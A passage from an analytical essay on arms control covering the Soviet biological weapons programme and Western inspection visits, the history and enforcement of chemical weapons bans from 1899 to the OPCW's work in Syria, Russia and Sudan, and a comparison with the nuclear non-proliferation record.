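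Higher death tolls still circulate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that put the figure as high as a thousand. The missing records make an exact count impossible, but a toll in the hundreds seems unlikely because Meselson's partly independent sources named nearly all the same people. For example, the government's list included 41 of the 42 autopsied patients and 46 of the 48 dead in the hospital lists.

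The study proved where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory had been doing with it. The BWC allows work on vaccines, and the team calculated that a very small release could have caused all the deaths. American intelligence analysts thought that the release must have been far larger, and Alibek later said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which fits what else is known about the programme. But because the treaty bans work according to its purpose, even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city did not prove a violation.

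### Two defectors and an admission

By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of worrying information about the Soviet programme, but it took a defector to make their leaders act. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He could name Biopreparat's institutes and say what each one did.

In 1990 the American and British governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They kept the matter private, partly because they did not want to weaken him, and did not use the treaty's complaint procedure. Gorbachev denied having an offensive programme but agreed to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991.

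As leader of independent Russia, Boris Yeltsin was more forthcoming. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were right. In April he ordered Russia to comply with the treaty, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause" of the Sverdlovsk deaths.

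Later that year Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States. He knew about more of Biopreparat's work than Pasechnik did. He had also been one of the Soviet hosts in January 1991, and he confirmed that they had deceived their visitors.

### What the visitors saw

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Diplomats had negotiated the details of the January 1991 visits at such length that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the team out of some laboratories by citing quarantine rules that Kelly considered spurious. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts passed off test chambers as agricultural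 equipment.

After Yeltsin's admission, the three governments tried to set firmer rules for the visits. In the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The agreement got off to a poor start that November, when a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on, and the commission then found nothing wrong.

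American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. In 1999, a British minister answering a parliamentary question gave the dates of these visits but withheld the sites' names to protect commercial confidentiality. Kelly published the names three years later. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, he wrote, the teams found evidence of weapons work since 1975, including large production plants in buildings hardened against attack and space for weapon-filling lines. At Obolensk, which they were visiting for the second time, they mainly looked for signs that the work had stopped.

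The Russian hosts limited what the teams could see by defining each site in legal terms. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the teams, but the hosts treated these organisations as separate sites, which the teams could enter only by giving up visits elsewhere. The teams never got into the military institutes.

Russia also insisted on visits in return. In February and March 1994 its inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, as well as an American animal disease laboratory and a vaccine company in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, in Indiana, had been a germ weapons plant in the Second World War and had long been derelict. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believed the company's anger spread through the American drug industry and contributed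 to the US rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001.

The process then gradually stopped. Russia wanted detailed rules before it would discuss its military sites, and it asked for access to American and British facilities in other countries. In 1994 the British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, but Russia's eventual account fell far short of what they had expected. The American and British governments had other business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed, and neither pressed Russia further. The last exchange was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was ever an offensive programme.

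### Would routine inspection have exposed it?

Kelly concluded from his own experience that no inspection procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. Defectors had told his teams which buildings to ask for and what had gone on inside them, but the teams still did not find what he called a "smoking gun". A routine inspector in 1980 would have had no defector's account, and would have visited an institute that really did make some medicines, where his hosts had rehearsed their answers. The most sensitive work could have stayed in military laboratories, which the Soviet Union would have described as defensive or left out of its declarations. Davis adds that the programme's leaders expected arms inspections to become more intrusive and wanted production facilities small and mobile enough to escape them.

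The visits support the case for inspection because the visitors learned a lot under bad conditions. They had little time at each site and could not collect samples freely, yet they caught officials contradicting their own staff in 1991 and found incriminating buildings at three of the four sites they saw in 1993 and 1994. Regular inspectors would have had some seventeen years to notice that a supposed medicine factory had far more capacity than it needed. It would also have been hard to remove the evidence from about fifty sites repeatedly. Biopreparat's civilian disguise would have worked against it, since states would have had to declare nominally civilian plants of this kind.

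The Soviet leadership also seems to have reacted to the prospect of inspectors. Papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official, show that by November 1986 the Politburo was setting deadlines for destroying biological weapons stocks and filling lines. It expected the coming treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreigners into Soviet plants. The military obtained repeated extensions and advanced research continued, but the stocks were destroyed.

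This evidence suggests that routine inspection would have made large-scale production very hard to sustain but would have restricted research much less. Inspections might never have proved a violation. But a right to investigate suspicious events would have changed the argument over Sverdlovsk. The autopsies pointed to inhaled anthrax within weeks of the first deaths. If outside experts had been able to examine them in 1979, they would not have spent the next decade debating whether contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

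None of this was on offer when governments wrote the treaty, and the realistic alternative was probably no treaty. Without one, the Soviet programme might still have gone ahead, and Britain and the United States would have had no Soviet promise to hold Gorbachev to in 1990.

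## Chemical weapons: a ban, inspectors and repeated use

Unlike the BWC, the CWC has inspectors, but members have still broken it. OPCW investigators have blamed Syria for six chemical attacks, and other governments accuse Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons. Governments took almost a century to reach this treaty, first banning one way of delivering gas, then the use of gas in war, and finally the weapons themselves.

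### The first bans and their gaps

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Hardly any such weapons existed yet. The United States declined to join, and its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that choking men with gas was no worse than drowning them by torpedoing their ship at night.

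The ban covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas, and Germany exploited both limits. In October 1914 its army fired shells that contained shrapnel as well as an irritant, so spreading gas was not their sole purpose. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders in their own trenches rather than from projectiles. German officials also said that France had used tear gas first.

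Better drafting of the Hague declaration would probably not have kept gas out of the war. Another Hague agreement already banned poison as a weapon. After Britain and France responded with their own gas, all sides fired millions of gas shells, which the declaration banned even on its narrowest reading. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million, though the Russian figures are little better than guesses.

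The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited all use of poisonous gas in war, however an army delivered it, but let states keep the weapons. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations that reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first against another member. They would no longer be bound if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

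The Protocol also had no inspectors, no procedure for investigating an attack and no penalties. The main armies refrained from using gas on European battlefields in the Second World War, but several governments used it elsewhere.

### Gas after 1925

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using mustard gas that December, although both countries belonged to the Protocol. Historians often repeat a Soviet estimate of 15,000 chemical casualties, nearly a third of all Ethiopian casualties, but nobody kept reliable counts. Italy defended the attacks as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion. The sanctions left out oil, and the League did not expand them in response to the gas attacks. The Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, described the attacks to the League's assembly in June 1936,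 and the League lifted the sanctions the following month.

Japan used gas against Chinese forces from 1937 until 1945. Chinese historians count some 2,000 attacks and more than 80,000 casualties, about 10,000 of them fatal, while wartime Chinese records give lower figures. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. When China complained, the League's council restated in May 1938 that international law condemned poison gas, and asked members to share any information they had. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas. After the war, Allied prosecutors at the Tokyo trial left gas out of their case against Japan's leaders.

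Egypt used gas in the civil war in North Yemen between 1963 and 1967, killing perhaps 1,500 people. An attack on the village of Kitaf in January 1967 killed about 200 of them. The Red Cross sent doctors to another village that May, and a Swiss forensic institute concluded from their evidence that the victims had died of poison gas. Egypt denied using gas. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, said the facts were in dispute and he had no means of establishing them. No government penalized Egypt for the gas attacks.

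Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran between 1983 and 1988 were the largest since the First World War. Estimates of Iranian deaths range from several thousand to about 20,000, and tens of thousands of survivors have needed long-term treatment. In March 1988 Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians.

UN experts examined Iranian casualties in 1984 and confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent, so nobody could claim not to know. The experts returned repeatedly over the next four years. The Security Council deplored the use of chemical weapons in general terms. Its president first named Iraq in a March 1986 statement, but the Council imposed no sanctions. During the war, the United States gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions because it did not want Iran to win. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the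 Geneva Protocol and did not mention Iraq in their declaration. Iraq lost its chemical weapons only after its 1991 defeat in Kuwait, when UN inspectors destroyed them under the ceasefire terms.

Governments could largely excuse their inaction over Yemen by pointing to uncertainty about the facts, which inspectors could have helped to resolve. They had very little such excuse over Ethiopia, China or Iran, where they knew what had happened but had other priorities.

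### How the CWC works

Diplomats negotiated the CWC in Geneva through the 1980s, and the Iran-Iraq War gave them a reason to hurry. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* adds that the major powers had come to see chemical weapons as redundant alongside nuclear ones.

Like the BWC, the CWC bans things according to their purpose, covering any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine, although filling bombs with it is banned. Police may also use tear gas against a riot, but the treaty prohibits its use as a method of warfare. Members promise to observe the ban "under any circumstances" and may not attach reservations to it, so an enemy's gas attack no longer excuses one in return.

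Within 30 days of joining, a state has to declare any chemical weapons it holds, where they are, and any plant that has produced them since 1946. OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare what they find with the declaration.

Members then destroy their declared stockpiles while inspectors watch and confirm the amounts. Eight members have declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes. That figure excludes any weapons that governments did not declare. Still, no other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon that armies had used, and this seems to outweigh the delays.

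The third part is routine inspection of the chemical industry, which helped design the rules. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, from warfare agents with almost no civilian use to ordinary industrial products that can also serve as weapon ingredients. Companies report what they make to their governments, which pass the figures to the OPCW. In a normal year, the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections among roughly 5,000 eligible sites. Inspectors check that a plant's activities match its government's declaration and that nobody is secretly making listed chemicals there.

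Finally, the treaty provides for places that nobody has declared. Under Article IX, a member can ask another to clarify a suspicious matter, and the other has ten days to answer. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which would run as follows:

1. The requesting state names the site and gives the evidence for its suspicion.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive. That takes a three-quarters majority.
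3. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
4. It has to bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. It may cover up secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it may not refuse the inspection.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, for understandable reasons. An inspection that found nothing could clear a guilty government, which can take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into a site, long enough to move a good deal of evidence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew about the site, and could expect a demand to inspect one of its own. But after 29 years without a request, a state with something to hide probably fears the procedure less than the treaty's drafters intended.

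The OPCW has few ways to punish a violator. Its members can suspend the violator's rights in the organisation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer a grave case to the Security Council. They decide by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. But only the Security Council can authorise force or order states to impose sanctions, and its permanent members can veto both.

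### Syria gives up part of its arsenal

Syria began its chemical weapons programme in the 1970s, mainly to deter Israel, and stayed outside the CWC. On 21 August 2013, during the civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) repeats an estimate of 1,400 deaths, though some other counts are much lower. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

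President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. On 14 September American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan for Syria to disarm instead, and Syria joined the CWC the same day. It did so under pressure from both powers and to avoid the strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The Security Council unanimously backed the plan in Resolution 2118, which Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026) describes.

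Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships removed all of them by June 2014, while Syria was at war, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. The treaty supplied the inspectors and the procedures, but Syria had ignored it for twenty years and signed only under the threat of American missile strikes.

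The government of Bashar al-Assad kept part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons. Counts of the attacks depend on the standard of proof. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 between 2012 and 2018. It attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government and found that some nine in ten came after Ghouta. OPCW fact-finders, who examined fewer allegations and wanted stronger evidence, concluded that someone had used chemical weapons, or probably had, in 20 cases. Most of these attacks involved chlorine, which Syria had not needed to give up in 2014 because it has so many lawful uses.

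### Naming the attacker

In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who had carried out confirmed chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed around 90 people. It blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed in November 2017.

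Members of the OPCW got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new Investigation and Identification Team has since published five reports. In the first, investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once, at a hospital, with chlorine, according to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The team later blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The Douma attack killed 43 named people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. In its fourth report, the team blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. In the fifth, from January 2026, it blamed the Syrian air force for a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr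 Zeita that injured 35 named people, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

Syria and Russia denied all of this at the time. The dispute over Douma was the fiercest, because two former OPCW inspectors argued that someone might have staged the scene. The identification team rejected that possibility after a two-year investigation. The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's. But the two teams have together attributed ten attacks to the Syrian government, and discoveries since Assad's fall have made the denials much harder to believe.

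### Penalties for Syria

The United States responded to the Khan Shaykhun attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. A year later, after the Douma attack, it joined Britain and France in striking three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Security Council had authorised neither operation, and many international lawyers consider both illegal.

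The first strike did not stop the attacks, since those at Saraqib and Douma came afterwards. The second may have done more to stop them, as the main accusation after April 2018 is the United States' claim of a single chlorine attack in May 2019. But by then Assad's forces had recaptured the suburbs of Damascus and were winning the war, so they also had less need of chemical weapons.

The OPCW moved more slowly. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks and everything else it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, the Oman Observer reported. Newsday notes that the OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before.

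Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation, but it could still attend meetings and circulate documents. A government fighting for survival probably cared little about this. Harsher penalties needed Security Council approval, and in February 2017 Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

### What Assad's government had hidden

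OPCW staff had known since 2014 that Syria's declaration had problems. They raised 26 issues and had resolved only 7 by May 2026. Several of the unresolved issues concerned large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. The inspectors could ask questions and take samples, but they could not find the missing weapons while Assad was in power.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites and the files. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that it had information on more than 100 locations that might have played a part in the programme, beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of these additional locations. They had found a warfare agent in buried, corroded barrels, and Syrian officials were investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo.

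That same month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those from the attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that Syrian authorities had arrested 18 suspects. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago.

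In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of these bombs. Its director-general said in a speech that this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons it had verified in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. In early November inspectors found equipment that they believe was also part of the programme.

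The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons program may never be known. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall to keep their contents from extremists, and may have destroyed evidence. Iran's war with the United States and Israel forced inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026 and delayed their work for weeks. Flatoff quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as doubting that the country can ever produce "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

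On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The suspension was supposed to last until Syria had met all the demands of 2020, but 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Abdulghany explains that members had created an exception the previous November that let the Council take progress into account. The exception seems reasonable, because the government that now held the seat was helping to expose the weapons. But the only suspension in the OPCW's history ended because a civil war removed the violator, not because the penalty changed its behaviour.

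### Poisonings and tear gas: the case against Russia

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after coming into contact with the same substance. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification but did not say who was responsible. Britain accused Russia, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in response to the attack. In 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised it. Russia denies involvement.

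The treaty bans any toxic chemical used to kill, so Novichok weapons were already illegal when members added Novichoks to its strictest list in 2019. But their earlier absence from the treaty's lists affected declarations and routine inspections, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the omission as a loophole that Russia exploited.

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok nerve agent, and OPCW laboratories confirmed an agent of that type in his samples. In October 2021, 45 members used Article IX to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia answered with questions of its own, and no member followed up by requesting a challenge inspection.

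Navalny died in an Arctic prison camp in February 2024. Britain and several European allies say that he was killed by epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, Hiru News reports. The evidence for this comes from those governments and their laboratories. On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two state research institutes for allegedly developing the poisons used against Skripal and Navalny. The UK government (2026) named the institutes as SC Signal and GNIII VM, a military medical centre. The sanctions may embarrass the scientists and make foreign purchases harder, but they are unlikely to do the Russian state much harm.

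The OPCW has confirmed that a riot control agent was used on the battlefield in Ukraine. It blamed neither side, and Russia and Ukraine accuse each other (The Moscow Times, 2025). OPCW specialists visited at Ukraine's request and published three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. For the first, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). The later reports confirmed CS in further incidents. The gas is not normally lethal, and any police force may own it, but using it as a weapon of war breaks the CWC.

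The broader charges against Russia come from its opponents. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches by October 2025. The UK government repeated that figure to the Executive Council and urged the OPCW to identify those responsible. The United States determined in 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. That admission, and the fact that Ukraine controlled the trenches in question, make Russian use of tear gas very likely, but the public evidence for chloropicrin is weaker.

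### The accusations against Sudan

The United States sanctioned General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army and its de facto ruler, in January 2025. It alleged that the army had used chemical weapons in its war against a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, but published no evidence. That April it formally determined that Sudan had used them in 2024, and it imposed sanctions on the country in June. Sudan denied the charge. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan also complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW.

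Journalists later provided public evidence. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 published an investigation into two September 2024 incidents in which the army may have used chlorine. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) calls this the first public support for the American claim. In 2026 *The Washington Post* described videos, documents and messages that pointed to a secret programme to make and test chlorine bombs. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, told The National (2026) that the material was consistent with a chemical weapons programme but did not establish whether the army had used the weapon.

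Sudan set up its own committee, which told the OPCW in July 2026 that it had found no evidence of chemical attacks at the places it examined. The American ambassador to the OPCW replied that a domestic inquiry could not replace independent verification, and the United States added restrictions on Sudanese airlines that month. Sudan says it invited American experts to come and look and got no reply, according to Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*.

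The OPCW itself has confirmed nothing about Sudan. Several members have asked the country for clarification under Article IX. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 the director-general offered technical help with Sudan's domestic investigation and asked members to share what they knew. Sudan has been sitting on the Executive Council, which is considering its case, but will lose its seat in May 2027. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) presents this as a setback. It may be one, since three African countries that joined the Council with Sudan are staying on, but Rwanda is also leaving and faces no such accusation.

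A challenge inspection would suit this case unusually well. The accusers say they have evidence, the alleged workshops are physical sites, and Sudan has no veto in The Hague. Inspectors might not be able to travel there safely because of the war, and the US government may still hope for a private settlement. But it is hard to think of a case in which members would use the procedure if they will not use it in this one.

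### Hidden stocks and known attacks

Most of the weapons the OPCW has failed to detect were in storage. Syria kept a reserve for eleven years after promising to give up all its chemical weapons. Libya kept a smaller one. It declared its mustard gas after joining the CWC in 2004, but several hundred more filled shells stayed undeclared until a new government revealed them after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Salisbury poisoning followed five months later. If Britain is right that Russia was responsible, Russia had kept or made a nerve agent that no inspector had seen.

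Routine inspections cover the sites that governments declare, so these results are to be expected. The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but the OPCW could not order one on its own authority in Syria, Libya or Russia, and no member requested one.

Chemical attacks are much harder to hide than stockpiles because they leave casualties, contaminated ground and, in recent years, a lot of video. Investigators have confirmed chemical use in Iran, Syria and Ukraine, sometimes within weeks. They have more trouble identifying the attacker, partly because governments have often denied them the authority to do so. The UN team in Ghouta had no mandate to assign blame, and Russia's veto ended the joint team that did.

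The failures over Iraq and Syria were mainly failures to punish, which better instruments would not have prevented. UN experts had established Iraq's guilt by the mid-1980s, but Iraq was fighting a country that the United States feared more. Investigators also established Syria's guilt, but Russia shielded it, and Russia can shield itself too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants stronger enforcement under the CWC, but the treaty's members have already used the main penalty they control, and Assad ignored it.

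The institute also describes a once robust norm that is now eroding, but this seems to overstate how strong the norm was. Iraq's attacks in the 1980s killed far more people than all the chemical attacks since the CWC came into force, and no organisation took away Iraq's vote because of them.

Syria made its largest concessions on chemical weapons in September 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it and Russia wanted to prevent that. Both powers wanted the chemicals removed, and within ten months about 1,300 tonnes had left the country. The United States and Russia then disagreed for the rest of Assad's rule, and the OPCW kept documenting a violation it had no power to end.

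## How the biological, chemical and nuclear records compare

Chemical weapons have the worst record of the three on use, but arguably the best on states destroying what they had. Nuclear weapons have the opposite record. No state has used one in war since 1945, but nine states have them and none plans to give them up. Whether the two bans are stronger or weaker evidence than the nuclear record therefore depends on whether the claim is about use or disarmament.

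| | Not building the weapon | Giving up stocks | Not using the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ten states have built it. Nearly all the others have promised not to. | Warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Nine states keep them. | No use in war since 1945. |
| Biological | Nearly all states have promised not to. The Soviet Union broke the promise on a huge scale. | The United States gave up its stocks openly. Nobody checks whether others have. | Little known use by states since 1945, though an attack might pass for a natural outbreak. |
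| Chemical | Nearly all states have promised not to. Syria and probably Russia broke the promise. | Members destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. Syria and Libya hid some. | Repeated use, before and after the ban. |

Nuclear restraint mostly means not using weapons that states have built and kept. Stockpiles have shrunk greatly since 1986, but the United States and Russia still own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads and could destroy each other many times over.

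The biological record is odd because the Soviet Union went to great trouble to acquire weapons that it is not known to have used in war. Historians have established no large-scale use of biological weapons by a state since Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. The later cases are mostly suspected poisonings of individuals, and some of these are hard to classify as either biological or chemical. If Britain is right that Russia killed Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, the murder broke both bans, because the BWC covers toxins as well as germs.

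### The nuclear record

By the usual counts, about thirty governments have looked into building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them by the 1970s, so they have spread much more slowly than he feared.

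Governments have given up nuclear weapons, or plans to build them, for different reasons. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s after a long domestic debate. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil wound down rival programmes and then agreed to inspect each other. Libya handed over its equipment after secret talks with Britain and the United States in 2003. South Africa is the only state to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them. It had six, which it disclosed in 1993, after they were gone. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory back to Russia by the end of 1996.

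Some people argue that this order always had a sovereign, because the two superpowers together could make most other states comply.

Nuclear weapons have come close to being used several times. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training scenario of a full Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American air defence command. Officers checked with their radar stations and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that a real attack would be bigger and reported a false alarm.

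Two months later NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its forces on alert. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, cites this as an example of one side mistaking the other's routine exercise for preparation for an attack, though historians still disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the warning reached President Yeltsin.

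These incidents are hard to weigh. A person or a second sensor contradicted each false alarm, so one could argue that the safeguards worked every time. But Petrov was following his own judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning up the chain. Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch. The incidents show that the danger was real, but not whether it was one in five or one in five hundred.

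The New START treaty capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each for the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the caps. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) explains that when the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries were without a limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Trump administration refused to keep observing the old limits because they did too little to restrain Russia and did not cover China's growing forces.

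Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but it may never have existed. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that Russia said it would hold its forces steady if the United States did, but that the American official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement". In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but an agreement of that sort does not limit arsenals.

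The loss of New START matters more for how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia build and keep than for whether they use them. The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed limits on their arsenals before 1972, yet they avoided nuclear war, even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Still, larger arsenals and less information about the other side's forces could make the next crisis harder to manage.

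### Did the nuclear order pass an easier test?

The BWC and the CWC require every member to give up the weapons they ban, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states that had tested a bomb by 1967. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. None of these nine nuclear-armed states ever accepted a deadline for disarming completely, so none is carrying out a promise to do so.

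Trager concludes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks that letting some states keep their nuclear weapons helped the nuclear treaty to work. States that may keep a weapon have a strong interest in stopping others from getting it, so they will help enforce the rules. They can also protect states that go without. Germany, Japan and South Korea gave up the bomb while under American nuclear protection, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up without such protection.

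Governments have twice considered nuclear agreements that more closely resembled the biological and chemical weapons bans. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan was never adopted. In 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty that bans such weapons outright, much as the BWC bans biological weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. These cases suggest that a nuclear treaty modelled on the two bans would have either failed or left out every nuclear-armed state.

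The five exempt states have a poor record on their promise to negotiate disarmament. China and France were expanding their stockpiles in the spring of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026). That year's conference to review how members were carrying out the treaty failed (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026), as had the conferences in 2015 and 2022.

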